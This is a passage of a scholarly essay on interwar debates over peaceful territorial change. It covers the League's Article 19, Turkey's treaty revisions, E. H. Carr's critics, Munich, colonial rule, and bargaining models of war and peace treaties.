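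On the border with Poland, by contrast, no bargain was in sight, and Germany had signed no plan for reopening it. But Poland had a vote in the Assembly and an ally in France. A failed application would have made the border look firmer, with the League's apparent approval. Hitler's government gave notice in October 1933 that it would leave the League, and afterwards changed the treaty by acting first, as it did when it sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936.

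Hungary had much less to bargain with, but an application still carried risks. Its neighbours could have blocked it, and a refusal would have hurt Hungary's campaign abroad for revision. A small success might have been almost as awkward at home, where politicians had promised voters the old borders and would have had to defend a compromise. They probably found the grievance more useful than any advice the Assembly was likely to give. Hungary's elder statesman, Count Apponyi, did set out the Hungarian view of Europe in a speech to the same Assembly that debated China's motion.

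On 31 July 1938 the Balkan Entente of Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia recognised Bulgaria's right to rearm, and on 23 August the Little Entente did the same for Hungary. Kunz counts both agreements as revisions of the peace treaties, though neither moved a border. Germany had been rearming openly for three years, which made the old arms limits hard to defend. Hungary got land that November, when Germany and Italy awarded it a strip of Czechoslovakia after the Munich Agreement.

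### Lausanne, Montreux and Alexandretta

Turkey revised its position more successfully than any other state between the wars, and it never used Article 19. It could not have invoked the article in 1923, because it did not join the League until July 1932.

The Allies had drawn up the Treaty of Sèvres in August 1920 to break up the Ottoman Empire. On the day it was signed, Britain, France and Italy also recognised areas of special interest for themselves in Anatolia, the heartland of modern Turkey, according to the US State Department. The Turkish nationalists rejected the treaty, and in 1922 they defeated the Greek army in Anatolia. Britain found few allies willing to go on fighting. The treaty signed at Lausanne on 24 July 1923 left all of Anatolia to Turkey, with no foreign areas of interest, and Turkey gave up its claims to territories outside its new frontiers.

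Lausanne also abolished the capitulations, the Ottoman version of the extraterritorial privileges that China was still complaining about in 1929. Turkey got rid of them twenty years before China did. The Allies did not want to fight Turkey's army, whereas China was divided by civil war in the early 1920s. Lausanne is a poor example of peaceful change, though, because the negotiators were mostly accepting the result of a war. Strictly speaking, they did not revise a treaty in force either, since Sèvres had never taken effect.

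The Montreux Straits Convention of July 1936 is a much better example. At Lausanne, Turkey had accepted a demilitarised zone along the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, supervised by an international commission. In April 1936 it wrote to the other parties that conditions in Europe had changed and asked for a new agreement. Turkey could have invoked Article 19 by then, but it went straight to the states whose consent it needed. They met at Montreux in June and agreed within a month that Turkey could fortify the Straits. Italy stayed away and accepted the convention two years later.

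Turkey chose a good moment. Germany had marched into the Rhineland only weeks before, so the other parties had an interest in rewarding a government that asked permission. Britain also wanted Turkey's friendship in case of trouble with Italy in the Mediterranean. The other parties gave up little by agreeing, and no land changed hands, because Turkey already owned the shores. If they had refused, Turkey might well have fortified the Straits anyway, though it did not need to threaten to openly.

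A second conference at Montreux, in 1937, agreed to end the capitulations in Egypt. Britain had promised its support in a treaty of alliance the previous August, which helped Egypt persuade the other powers. Kunz cites both Montreux conferences in his survey of peaceful change.

The Alexandretta dispute did involve land. The League's Council gave the district its own statute in May 1937. Turkish troops entered in 1938 with France's agreement, and a local assembly with a Turkish majority took over. France ceded the district to Turkey on 23 June 1939, the same day the two countries declared they would help each other in a Mediterranean war.

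The cession made sense for France, which needed Turkey more than it needed Alexandretta. But the district belonged to Syria, and the mandate obliged France to keep Syrian territory from passing to a foreign power. France had also signed a treaty in 1936 that would have led to Syrian independence, but it withheld ratification while it settled the matter with Turkey. The League's mandate system was supposed to protect peoples without governments of their own, but it did not stop France from trading away Syrian land.

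In all three cases Turkey could help or hurt the states whose agreement it needed. Bolivia had no comparable leverage over Chile. Few other claimants controlled a strait that the great powers cared about, so Turkey's success does not show that Hungary or Bolivia could have succeeded by asking more skilfully.

### Explaining why so few states used the article

Ku names the need for unanimity as one reason, and it fits Hungary's case well. But no application got as far as a vote. Bolivia's request failed on a legal opinion, and in 1925 the mention of Article 19 disappeared in redrafting. The unanimity rule probably mattered mostly because it discouraged states from applying. Hill reports that Colombia proposed in 1921 to drop the unanimity requirement for Assembly decisions regarding articles of the Covenant, but then withdrew the proposal.

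Even with majority voting, the Assembly could only have given advice. Ku quotes the political scientist Pitman Potter, who wrote in 1943 that the problem was one of "community promotion and even, potentially, enforcement, of revision". The Assembly's moral support mattered most to states with little other leverage, and those were the states that applied. Germany and Turkey could get more by other means and had less reason to risk a public refusal.

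The narrow wording of Article 19 seems less important. Lawyers argued for years about whether the article was merely *rebus sic stantibus* in another form. Kunz lists McNair and Fauchille among those who thought so and sides with Brierly and Lauterpacht against them, partly because that doctrine ends a treaty, whereas Article 19 was meant to have it revised. The word "inapplicable" was an obstacle for Bolivia, but Germany and Hungary could have relied on the other half of the article, about conditions that endangered peace. In the 1930s they could easily have shown such a danger, though they were a large part of it themselves.

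These appeals all failed because the holders refused revision, from Chile in 1921 to the treaty powers in 1925. But a revision procedure is only needed when the holder refuses, so the question is why holders could refuse at so little risk. Chile, for example, risked neither sanctions nor the loss of the League's protection. It only had to make a speech and offer to talk.

Claimants also preferred other methods, not all of them violent. Peru turned from the League to arbitration and American mediation, and China got Shandong back at a conference. Germany made gains by negotiation before 1933 and by faits accomplis afterwards. This preference, together with the fact that the Assembly could only give advice under Article 19, probably explains most of the article's disuse. A stronger article might have brought some of these disputes back to the League, though it would hardly have brought back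 Hitler's.

Two disputes are too few to show how often such a procedure could succeed. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because states with a better route took it, and those that turned to Article 19 had claims that would have been difficult under almost any rules. The article may have had indirect effects as well, since Chile offered direct talks while the request was before the Assembly and might not have done so otherwise.

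The appeals are therefore weak evidence of how states holding territory would respond to a procedure that put some pressure on them, such as the one in Cecil's draft.

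## The argument that order serves those who hold, and the replies

By the late 1930s, the failure of Article 19 had become one piece of evidence in a much wider argument about international order. E. H. Carr made the best-known version of that argument in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, published in September 1939. He had spent twenty years in the British Foreign Office before taking up a chair in international politics at Aberystwyth in Wales. He supported appeasement, Neville Chamberlain's policy of keeping the peace by meeting some of Germany's demands. Peter Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, calls appeasement the book's chief policy recommendation, but notes that Britain had abandoned it, at least towards Germany, long before the book went to print.

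### Carr's four premises

Carr did not number his premises, but his argument comes down to four, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Peace is not an equal interest of all states. A satisfied power gains more from it than a dissatisfied one, because peace leaves things as they are.
2. Holders equate their own security with the general good, usually without noticing.
3. Law records past power. A treaty fixes the terms that the stronger side could get on the day of signing.
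4. Change therefore needs a mechanism that answers to power as well as to justice.

Carr first attacked a doctrine he called the harmony of interests. Economists since Adam Smith had taught that people who pursue their own gain also serve the community. Carr thought liberal writers had extended this to states and concluded that any government that disturbed the peace must have miscalculated. He replied that the shared wish for peace hides a disagreement, because some states hope to keep the status quo without fighting and others hope to change it without fighting, a point Domsalla highlights in notes on the book.

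Carr counted collective security, disarmament and free trade among the principles that served satisfied nations in this way. Peter Wilson quotes Carr's description of such principles as "the unconscious reflexions of national policy". If they are unconscious, a statesman cannot answer the charge by proving his sincerity. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India and a keen expansionist, would have been a good example. In 1908, when Britain ruled about a fifth of the world's land, he praised exact boundaries as "a check to territorial cupidity, and an agency of peace" (quoted in Goettlich 2025, *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*).

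Carr illustrates his view of law with the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders. Germany had offered a similar treaty in 1922, when it feared France, but France turned it down. By 1925 the two countries feared each other, and both signed. By 1936 Germany was no longer afraid, and its troops marched into the Rhineland. The balance of fear that had produced the treaty lasted only a few years, though the text never changed.

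Carr opened his chapter on peaceful change by citing Burke and Marx, who was writing on the Eastern question in 1853, to show that thinkers of every shade of opinion had seen the need for political change. He looked to industrial relations for a model of change between states, since he did not expect a court or parliament to bring it about. Workers had improved their position through strikes and threats to strike. Employers made concessions, partly from a sense of justice and partly from fear of something worse, and in time both sides came to prefer conciliation and arbitration. Carr hoped that dissatisfied powers might learn to trust negotiation in the same way, though he expected threats of force to come first. He thought the states that benefited most from the existing order would have to concede enough to make it tolerable to those that benefited least.

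The comparison between strikes and threats of war is weak in two places. Strikers withhold their own labour, whereas a government that threatens war is threatening to kill people and take what they have. An employer who raises wages also still owns the factory and can refuse the next demand, while a state that hands over a fortified border may be unable to refuse any later demand.

### Zimmern's replies

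In *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern*, Rood (2025) checked all of Carr's quotations from Zimmern, one of Carr's main targets, against the originals. Zimmern was professor of international relations at Oxford and had drafted a British proposal for the League Covenant. Rood found that Carr had joined two passages from different parts of a lecture, which made Zimmern seem to blame the League's failure on stupidity. Carr also accused Zimmern of believing in a harmony of interests, but cited no text in which Zimmern defended the idea.

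Zimmern had attacked the idea years earlier. In 1922 he wrote that nobody begrudged Britain its selfish interests, but other countries were infuriated by its calm assumption that what suited Britain must suit them too. In 1924 he teased the Conservatives for opposing the Geneva Protocol, a plan to strengthen the Covenant's rules on disputes. Even if it did freeze the status quo, he asked, were Britons not among the "Haves" of this world? The language of haves and have-nots was common by the time Carr used it. Zimmern had reviewed a 1935 book in which two American journalists argued that the haves wanted peace, the have-nots wanted justice, and the haves would have to pay.

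So the liberals Carr named were less naive than he claimed. But these passages support his first premise, because they show Zimmern knew that Britain had more to gain from a peaceful world than most countries did. He disagreed with Carr about who the have-nots were. In 1938 he wrote that they were not simply Germany, Italy and Japan but the fifty or more states that were weaker still. He thought those three were spending what they had on arms, and that territory would not satisfy them because the quarrel was between moral systems.

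Zimmern's other objection was philosophical. Reviewing *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, he judged three quarters of its attack on Woodrow Wilson to be justified, but he could not accept Carr's advice to demolish the current utopia and build a new one that would one day fall to the same arguments. If every principle reflects somebody's interest, Germany's appeals to justice reflect German interests, and Carr has no ground for preferring them to Britain's appeals to order. Norman Angell, another of Carr's targets, complained that the book comforted the followers of Marx and Hitler about equally. Carr insisted that politics needs morality as well as power, and he plainly thought some changes fairer than others, but he never explained how a moral standard could survive his own criticism. Rood concludes that the tension is real.

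### Law as a cloak, and Lauterpacht's legislature

Georg Schwarzenberger, a refugee from Germany who taught international law in London, was at least as sceptical as Carr about law. In *Power Politics* (1941) he treated it as a cover for interest, with states acting on their power and describing the result in legal terms. His later work recognised that this fits some law much better than other law. He came to distinguish a law of power, which the strong impose, from a law of reciprocity, which states observe because each wants the same treatment in return, and he had a third category for communities that share common aims. A peace treaty that moves a border belongs to the law of power, while the rules protecting ambassadors are reciprocal, and Denmark gains from them much as the United States does.

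A ban on conquest is harder to classify. It is reciprocal in form, because every state gives up the same right. But that right was worth a great deal to Germany in 1938 and nothing to Luxembourg. So even if the great powers wrote the ban for their own purposes, it can restrict them more than other states.

The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht accepted much of the argument that legal order serves the powers that already hold territory, but he drew a different conclusion. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, published in C. A. W. Manning's collection *Peaceful Change* (1937), he argued that peaceful change would become a legal institution only when states took on a duty to accept changes decreed by a competent international body. All law reflects past power, including a country's property law, but a legislature can amend a country's laws. On this view, Carr had identified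 a missing international institution but mistaken its absence for a feature of law itself. Article 19 did not meet Lauterpacht's condition because it created no duty to accept such changes.

Such a legislature would be hard to create. Carr thought that it presupposed a political community which did not exist between states. He also argued that, without an agreed standard of fairness, an international tribunal asked to settle political claims was, in Zimmern's phrase, "an array of wigs and gowns vociferating in emptiness". Frederick Schuman, an American political scientist, campaigned for a federal union of democracies, but admitted in 1941 that anything so sensible had no chance until it was too late.

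Lauterpacht's body could have bound an unwilling holder, which nothing in the Covenant could do, but states would have had to agree on how to count its votes, and that would have been a dispute about power. If each state had one vote, small holders such as Romania and Yugoslavia would have had many allies, and few claims would have passed. Weighting votes by population or wealth would have let the great powers redraw everyone else's borders.

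### The Paris conference of 1937

The International Studies Conference, founded in 1928 to bring together research institutes from different countries, made the fullest attempt to find a mechanism for peaceful change. About 50 people attended its London meeting on collective security in June 1935. Imlay (2025), in *The International Studies Conference, peaceful change, and the transformation of international studies*, describes how the Americans at the meeting pressed for peaceful change as the next subject. Allen Dulles, who later ran the CIA, said Americans suspected that collective security was a device to "maintain a particular status quo rather than to maintain the peace". The conference agreed to take up the subject, and in the summer of 1937 some 150 participants from about 20 countries spent a week discussing it in Paris.

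The conference's results disappointed nearly everybody. Maurice Bourquin, the Belgian jurist who summed up the proceedings, offered "Stability on the one hand, movement on the other". The American Vera Micheles Dean regretted that most foreign delegates identified with the official views of their governments. German and Italian scholars defended their countries' policies in the name of realism, according to work by Kristensen and Wæver that Rood cites. Malcolm Davis of the Carnegie Endowment had predicted as much shortly before the conference, writing that most nations wanted either to keep what they had or to get something.

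The Paris conference was better evidence for Carr's second premise than his quotations from Zimmern. The participants were scholars meeting privately, so they were freer than diplomats to disagree with their governments, but on the whole they did not (the Germans and Italians could hardly have done so safely). Davis made a partial exception for the United States, which he thought could take a comparatively disinterested view, though his opinion may have reflected his own position as a citizen of a rich country with no significant border disputes.

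Henry Angus, a Canadian social scientist, warned in *The Problem of Peaceful Change in the Pacific Area* (1937) that peaceful change would itself favor the strong. A procedure meant to prevent wars has to deal first with claimants that could start one. In the Pacific, Japan was such a claimant and China was not, although China's grievances were older and in many ways better. A mechanism that responds to power, as Carr's does, would address Japan's claims and delay China's. Carr could reply that ignoring power does not make it go away. That is true, but a weak claimant still gains nothing from the ban on force and very little from peaceful change.

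In a report that the American committee sent to every delegation before the conference, Frederick Dunn argued against the idea of a remedy by considering the states that would have to give up territory. He argued that states live by self-help, since each must ultimately rely on its own strength. They therefore judge any proposal first by its effect on their relative power, and none will willingly accept a revision that makes it weaker. Dunn did not entirely dismiss the complaints of Germany, Italy and Japan, but he doubted their sincerity and saw little reason to think that concessions would satisfy them. His argument about self-help gives another reason for doubt, because if land adds to a state's strength, a state that has just gained some is better placed to demand more.

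Scholars disagree about where Dunn belongs in the quarrel between "utopians" and "realists" that Carr made famous. Peter Wilson lists him with the League-minded generation that Carr's readers rejected, whereas Imlay describes him as a leading promoter of power politics. Arnold Wolfers, a colleague at Yale, did not share Dunn's view of concessions. He argued in 1938 that major concessions to Germany, in Europe and the colonies, were the only alternative to war.

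Quincy Wright, who was also at Paris, still put collective security first and wanted states to revise the status quo only by consensus. Arnold Toynbee, the historian who directed studies at Chatham House in London, similarly wanted Britain to support collective security in *Peaceful Change or War?* (1936), but he also wanted the satisfied powers to offer lawful changes before others imposed them by force. Both men were answering the part of Carr's argument that counts a threat as a reason for change. If strong states can get land by threatening others, they have good reason to threaten again.

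Imlay agrees with Dunn, against Wright, that special procedures are unnecessary where all the parties agree. But parties sometimes agree only because a procedure has brought in a third state with something to offer, such as the United States in the Shandong dispute. Collective security could also make a state more willing to cede territory it holds, since a government that can count on help has less to fear from losing a defensible border. However, the same help would protect the state if it refused, which gives it less reason to cede anything. Toynbee and Wright never showed which effect would be larger, and nobody could test it while the League was failing to protect anyone.

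David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist, thought the others were wrong to focus on where borders lay. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed that states hand tasks such as running railways or managing a river to joint agencies that would work across borders. Governments would not have to move a border once it had stopped mattering very much. This challenges an assumption Carr and Dunn share, that what one side gains from a change the other must lose. If Hungarians in Transylvania could trade, travel and run their schools as freely as Hungarians in Budapest, Hungary might no longer mind Romania keeping the land.

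The American committee had a similar idea in 1937, when it commissioned a report on access to raw materials. But economic openness is not neutral either. Carr quoted a Yugoslav foreign minister and a Colombian president who complained that free trade did not favor the weak. Mitrany preferred planned agencies to free markets, which meets part of that complaint, but someone must still run the agencies. His plan also needs the holder's cooperation from the start. Romania would have had to let foreign officials into Transylvania while Hungary was still claiming it.

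After Paris the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for much of the work, stopped funding the conference's other national committees, and American scholars turned to power politics. By 1944 William Fox, a colleague of Dunn's, was advising readers to set aside peaceful change and concentrate on great-power relations. Imlay suspects that the question of peaceful change did harm. He argues that it sets a standard no international order can meet, and so makes every alternative to power politics look like a failure. His doubt is reasonable about procedures that can compel an unwilling holder, since the interwar debate found none that states would accept. It is less convincing about change in general, because Turkey had refortified the Straits by agreement only a year before the delegates met in Paris.

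### Munich as the test case

On 29 September 1938 the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France met at Munich and agreed that Czechoslovakia should hand over the Sudetenland, where about three million German speakers lived. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks. On 20 September its government had appealed to a 1925 treaty under which Germany had agreed to arbitrate disputes, but Britain and France had told it to withdraw the appeal.

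In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, Carr called the negotiations that led to the Munich Agreement the nearest approach in recent years to settling a major issue by peaceful change. Both elements he required were present, since Germany had become much stronger and the four powers recognised a moral criterion, national self-determination, which the Allies had refused to apply to the Sudeten Germans in 1919. He admitted that other aspects were less reassuring. But if the power relations of Europe made Czechoslovakia's loss of territory inevitable, he thought it better that this happen through negotiation than through war.

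Quincy Wright denied in 1939 that Munich was peaceful change. Germany had obtained the Sudetenland by threatening to invade, contrary to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and Czechoslovakia had agreed only because its allies abandoned it. Wright's dispute with Carr was partly about words, since Munich was peaceful change only in the negative sense that it happened without war, but they also disagreed about substance.

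One disagreement was about whether a just result can excuse the way a state gets it. The Sudeten Germans had a serious claim to self-determination, and most of them welcomed the transfer to Germany. Many districts would probably have chosen it in a free vote. The Munich Agreement provided for plebiscites in doubtful areas, but the powers never held them, and the new border left several hundred thousand Czechs inside Germany. The powers therefore applied self-determination, which Carr saw as the moral element in the bargain, only where it suited the stronger side.

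The word "inevitable" is also open to challenge. Fox (1985), in *E. H. Carr and political realism*, points out that Carr considered only the power relations of Europe. The rest of the world's strength would have been irrelevant only if Germany could have won a short war. Historians still disagree about how a war in 1938 would have gone, but Czechoslovakia had a modern army, strong border defenses and, if France had honored its alliance, French support. If borders are to change peacefully according to power, states need some way to measure power, and at Munich Britain and France relied on their own fears.

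Events then supported Dunn. Czechoslovakia's fortifications lay largely in the territory it gave up. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague almost without resistance, and Germany took over the Czech arms industry, which made it better equipped for the next war. Munich shows that a state that concedes land it needs for its defense can be left unable to protect the rest. It does not prove that concessions never satisfy a claimant, because Hitler was an unusual one.

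Munich fails even by Carr's own standard. He wanted the states that profited most from the existing order to make the sacrifices that change required. Britain and France, which had the two largest empires in the world, gave up nothing of their own, while Czechoslovakia, a country of about fifteen million people, gave up territory. Angus's warning would lead us to expect this outcome, since strong states made the bargain and a weak one held the land.

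Carr cut the passage on Munich and some of his criticism of the satisfied powers from the 1946 second edition. In the new preface he wrote that he had left the work substantially as he completed it in 1939, which Fox calls somewhat disingenuous. The cuts were small, but they left his general case for yielding to power without the one recent example he had thought came close to meeting his requirements. Later readers could find the theory more attractive because they no longer saw what he had applied it to.

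### The colonial objection

In March 1938, six months before the Munich Agreement, Chamberlain's government sounded out Hitler about a new arrangement for central Africa that would have given Germany some territory. Belgium and Portugal would have had to contribute land, and nobody had asked the Africans who lived there. Hitler was not interested, but the proposal was typical of a debate in which the most obvious concession the satisfied powers could offer was territory belonging to other people.

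The Paris conference treated colonies similarly. The American committee had grouped colonies with population and migration, under experts who included a former vice-governor of the Philippines. Imlay reports that Kristensen and the historian Tomoko Akami have criticised the conference for its ties to empire, and that hardly any of its members came from outside the West. Some participants worried about the inhabitants' welfare. Outside the conference, Zimmern wrote in 1939 that he would sooner see England's great private schools "nazified" than hand the Nyakyusa, a people of British-run Tanganyika, over to Germany. But the Nyakyusa had no more say in staying under Britain than they would have had in a transfer. George Padmore, a Trinidadian writer in London, opposed a transfer to Germany but did not accept British rule either, a position few people in the official debate took.

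Bans on conquest had worked like this long before the League. Goettlich shows that between 1815 and 1914 European states took no colonial territory from one another by force, although they conquered enormous areas from everyone else. Four of the 29 wars between Europeans from 1715 to 1814 were about colonial competition, but none of the 18 in the following hundred years was. He calls this restraint an "etiquette of thieves". Europeans regarded one another as civilised and therefore entitled to legal protection, but denied that status to the peoples whose land they were taking. In 1885, for example, Russian troops seized the oasis of Panjdeh from Afghan forces. Britain and Russia nearly went to war over it, then reached a settlement that left it in Russian hands.

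Goettlich's history supports a harsher version of Carr's second premise than Carr's own. Carr divided the world into satisfied and dissatisfied powers and proposed that the first group concede something to the second. If both groups were empires, as Britain and Japan were, this remedy only moved stolen land from one to the other. Colonised peoples, by contrast, wanted their own land back, and neither the ban on force nor the proposed procedures for change gave them a forum in which to ask for it.

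### From "holders benefit" to "the rule is unjustified"

A ban on force could be a good rule even if Carr's first three premises are all true. A law against burglary most benefits the people with the most to steal. That is no reason to legalize burglary, because people with very little also need what they have and cannot hire guards. To condemn such a law, a critic would have to show that it leaves some people worse off than a workable alternative would.

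Unequal benefit can instead be a reason to expect more of the states that gain most. In August 1936 Angell and Zimmern signed a letter to *The Times* with Gilbert Murray, Robert Cecil and the future prime minister Harold Macmillan, among others. They wrote that Britain, with an empire and a group of dominions to defend, had a greater interest than any other power in a rule of law whose burden others would share. Rood reads this as an admission that states which benefit more also carry more responsibility. On that view a satisfied power owes the others something for its security, such as a larger share of the cost of defending small states, or access to its markets. It could meet that obligation without moving a border or letting anyone else move one by force.

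The main reason for keeping the ban is that it protects weak states that hold territory. For Czechoslovakia or Finland, a rule that others obeyed was worth more than any army they could afford, though quantifying the gain requires a bargaining model. The ban also takes little from weak claimants. Bolivia could not have recovered its coast by fighting Chile, so it lost very little when war became illegal. It needed a hearing, which legalising war would not have provided.

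The states that give up most under a ban on force are powerful ones that want territory, and some of them have good claims. Self-determination gave the Sudeten Germans a case, whatever one thinks of the government that took it up. If there is no other procedure for changing borders, a ban on force blocks just claims like this along with unjust ones. Burglary laws do not have this defect, because a person who thinks someone else is holding his property can sue, and voters can change the rules on inheritance or land. The comparison with domestic law therefore supports the ban but, as Lauterpacht saw, counts against having it without such a procedure.

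Colonial subjects had a stronger complaint than any dissatisfied power. In 1937 the ban on force protected Britain's possession of Kenya against Germany but gave Kenyans no protection against Britain. It would be hard to justify this to a Kenyan by citing the benefits of peace among empires. But the fault was that the rule treated Britain, rather than Kenyans, as the holder of Kenya. Decolonization after 1945 eventually corrected this by recognising Kenyans as the holders, which a German conquest would not have done.

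## Bargaining models: who gains and who loses when force is banned

How much a claimant loses when states ban force depends on what it could have gained by threatening war. Carr held that threats drive change between states, but he had no way to work out how much change a given threat could produce. Political scientists have had a way to do this since the 1990s, when they began to treat war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this approach has displaced the older theory of war in widely used textbooks, although Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite.

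### The price of avoiding a war

War destroys things that both sides value. If two governments could foresee the result, both would therefore do better to agree on something close to it beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20). Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each between $31 and $69 is better for both than fighting.

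The $30 is each player's reservation value, the least it will accept in a deal. For a claimant to territory, this equals the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the cost of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied only if it expects more from fighting than it already has. Otherwise it cannot credibly threaten war. This definition is much stricter than the interwar usage. Under it, even Bolivia was satisfied in 1921, since it could not have beaten Chile.

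If the threat is credible and both sides know the odds, the holder does best by conceding just enough to make the claimant indifferent between accepting and fighting. The holder then keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell points out that in this simple version a holder would always rather concede than fight, however large the concession. He thinks this explains 1939 poorly, because Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

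### Three claimants before and after a ban

In a hypothetical example, a territory is worth 100 to each side, and each would lose 10 in a war over it, whoever won. States then ban force, and any state that attacks loses a further 45 through sanctions, lost trade or foreign help for its victim. These figures show how the effect of a ban varies with the claimant's strength.

| Claimant | Already holds | Chance of winning | Value of war without ban | Value of war with ban | Least the holder must give up without ban | Least the holder must give up with ban |
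|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | −5 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong | 50 | 0.9 | 80 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| Weak | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | −45 | 0 | 0 |

Without a ban, the evenly matched claimant expects 40 from war, twice what it has, so the holder must transfer at least 20 to keep the peace. A claimant that bargained well could get a transfer of up to 40, which would leave the holder no better off than if it fought. The ban makes the expected value of war negative for this claimant, so the holder no longer has to transfer anything.

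Without the ban, the strong claimant could take at least 30 from a weak holder. Under the ban, it expects to end up with only 35 if it attacks, less than the 50 it already has, so the weak holder keeps its land.

The weak claimant gains nothing with or without the ban, because it could not credibly threaten war in the first place. The ban may still protect the 20 it has. Its opponent, with a 0.9 chance of winning, would expect 80 from war, which is what it already holds. If that chance rose to 0.95, the opponent would expect 85 and could demand another 5. Under the ban, it would expect only 40 from war and could demand nothing.

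The critics are therefore right that a ban on force favors holders. It never helps a claimant gain anything, and it removes the threat that would have made some holders concede. But the holders who gain most in these examples are weak ones. A holder that faces only a weak claimant gains nothing, because it faced no threat. Strong holders may still benefit by spending less on defense. Powell notes that many models of war leave out the cost of the forces that deter an attack.

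These results depend on the size of the penalty. A strong claimant that held only 20 would expect 35 from war under the ban, so it could extract 15, compared with 60 without the ban. The penalty may also be smaller for some states than for others. If a great power could veto sanctions or withstand them, and so lost only 10 for attacking, the strong claimant would expect 70 from war and could still extract 20 from the weak holder. An ordinary state with an even chance of winning would face the full 45 and gain nothing. A ban enforced that unevenly would serve the strong. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland but did little else to punish it, and Finland ceded territory the following March.

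The weak claimant needs a procedure whose result does not depend on who would win a war. Advice under Article 19 would leave the figures unchanged. Cecil's draft of January 1919 would remove the penalty of 45 for attacking a holder that refused, so the evenly matched and strong claimants could credibly threaten war again. The weak claimant still could not, because it would still expect 0 from war.

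A procedure could instead penalize refusal. If a holder would lose 15 in aid or trade by rejecting a recommendation, it would give up anything worth less than 15, however weak the claimant. Other states would have to impose the penalty, so such a procedure needs outside enforcement, as the ban on force does.

### What the model leaves out

The table assumes that both sides know who would probably win. But, as Fearon stresses, governments know more about their own forces and resolve than others do, and they have reasons to exaggerate. If both players in his $100 game felt certain of victory, each would hold out for at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. A threat may therefore end in a war that neither side needed. A transfer of 20 moves value from the holder to the claimant, whereas a war between them destroys 20. This counts in favor of the ban, which also prevents wars that would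 have begun with a failed bluff.

A claimant may also be unable to promise that it will make no further demands. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of disputes over land that affected the two sides' future strength. If the evenly matched claimant's gain of 20 included the holder's fortifications, its chance of winning might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The claimant would then expect 70 from war and could demand another 30, leaving the holder with 30. The holder could have expected 40 by fighting at the start, so it would refuse to make the first concession if it cared enough about the long run. Dunn made much the same argument without using numbers.

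A reliable ban would reduce this danger. After the first transfer, the strengthened claimant would expect only 25 from a new attack, less than the 40 it now held. The holder could sell or exchange the land without inviting another demand. But the ban would also remove the threat that made the holder consider a concession, so it would need another reason to agree, such as payment.

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because neither side will accept only part of what it wants. Fearon doubted that the land itself was often the reason. Princes used to buy, sell and partition territory, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Fearon thought nationalism had made such bargains harder for leaders to strike. Powell argued that even an indivisible territory leaves room for a deal. The two sides could draw lots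 for it, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the losses that fighting would bring, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

Powell's logic is sound if governments care only about odds and costs, but it is hard to imagine a government telling its voters that it had lost a province in a lottery. A leader who would lose office for ceding a village may also prefer a war that is bad for the country. Lake and Wan describe a growing literature on how leaders' incentives differ from those of their states, but they consider doubts about decision-makers' rationality the main challenge to the theory. People may also be so attached to land that they will not give it up for money or even to save lives.

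### Why wars stopped ending in peace treaties

Before the Second World War, a defeated state usually signed a peace treaty soon after the fighting and formally gave up its claims. Fewer than a third of wars between states have ended that way since. In *The Vanishing Peace* (2014), Cameron Brown, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, used bargaining theory to explain the change. Brown argued that the territorial integrity norm, the expectation that states will not change borders by force, altered what each side could expect without a treaty.

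A victor now faces serious consequences if it annexes conquered land unilaterally, so the defeated state can hold out for better terms. The loser also gives up more by signing a treaty than it once did. Previously, it could give up a province, rebuild its army and take the province back, but under the norm a second war would make it the aggressor. According to Brown, treaties became harder to reach because the concessions in them would last.

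Brown tested the argument on all wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Neighbours with a settled boundary before the fighting were far more likely to sign a peace agreement than neighbours with a contested one, and they signed sooner. Before 1919 the opposite was true. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) cites Brown's figures for wars in which one side had captured territory. Fewer than 5 percent of peace accords restored the old boundaries before 1919, but over 90 percent did after 1970.

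These results fit the model well. When a boundary is settled, outsiders know who the lawful holder is, so a victor has little hope of keeping what it took. If the boundary is contested, each side can claim to be the lawful holder, so neither has much reason to give way. Brown also found that, as the norm grew stronger, neighbours with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than those with contested borders. The ban seems to protect clear title best and to leave many contested claims unresolved.

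O'Mahoney argues more broadly that other states stopped accepting war as a way to settle disputes, so a treaty dictated by the victor became like an unenforceable contract. The loser can stop fighting without accepting its loss and hope for help later. He compares two Japanese campaigns in China. In 1895 China ceded Taiwan and other territory to Japan by treaty. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the United States and the League announced that they would not recognise a treaty obtained by such means, and China and Japan signed only an armistice. A single comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it shows how outsiders can make a treaty signed under force less useful to the victor.

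The political scientist Tanisha Fazal suspects that governments avoid peace treaties because signing one would admit a state of war and expose them to the laws of war. O'Mahoney replies that Iran and Iraq accepted a Security Council resolution in place of a treaty, even though the resolution explicitly invoked the Geneva Convention on prisoners. Fazal's regression analysis of twentieth-century wars, in *Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties*, found that UN members were no less likely than other states to sign peace treaties, and perhaps more likely. This is a problem for any theory that relies on formal UN membership. The norm could still have mattered, because outsiders can refuse to recognise a conquest whether or not the conqueror belongs to the UN.

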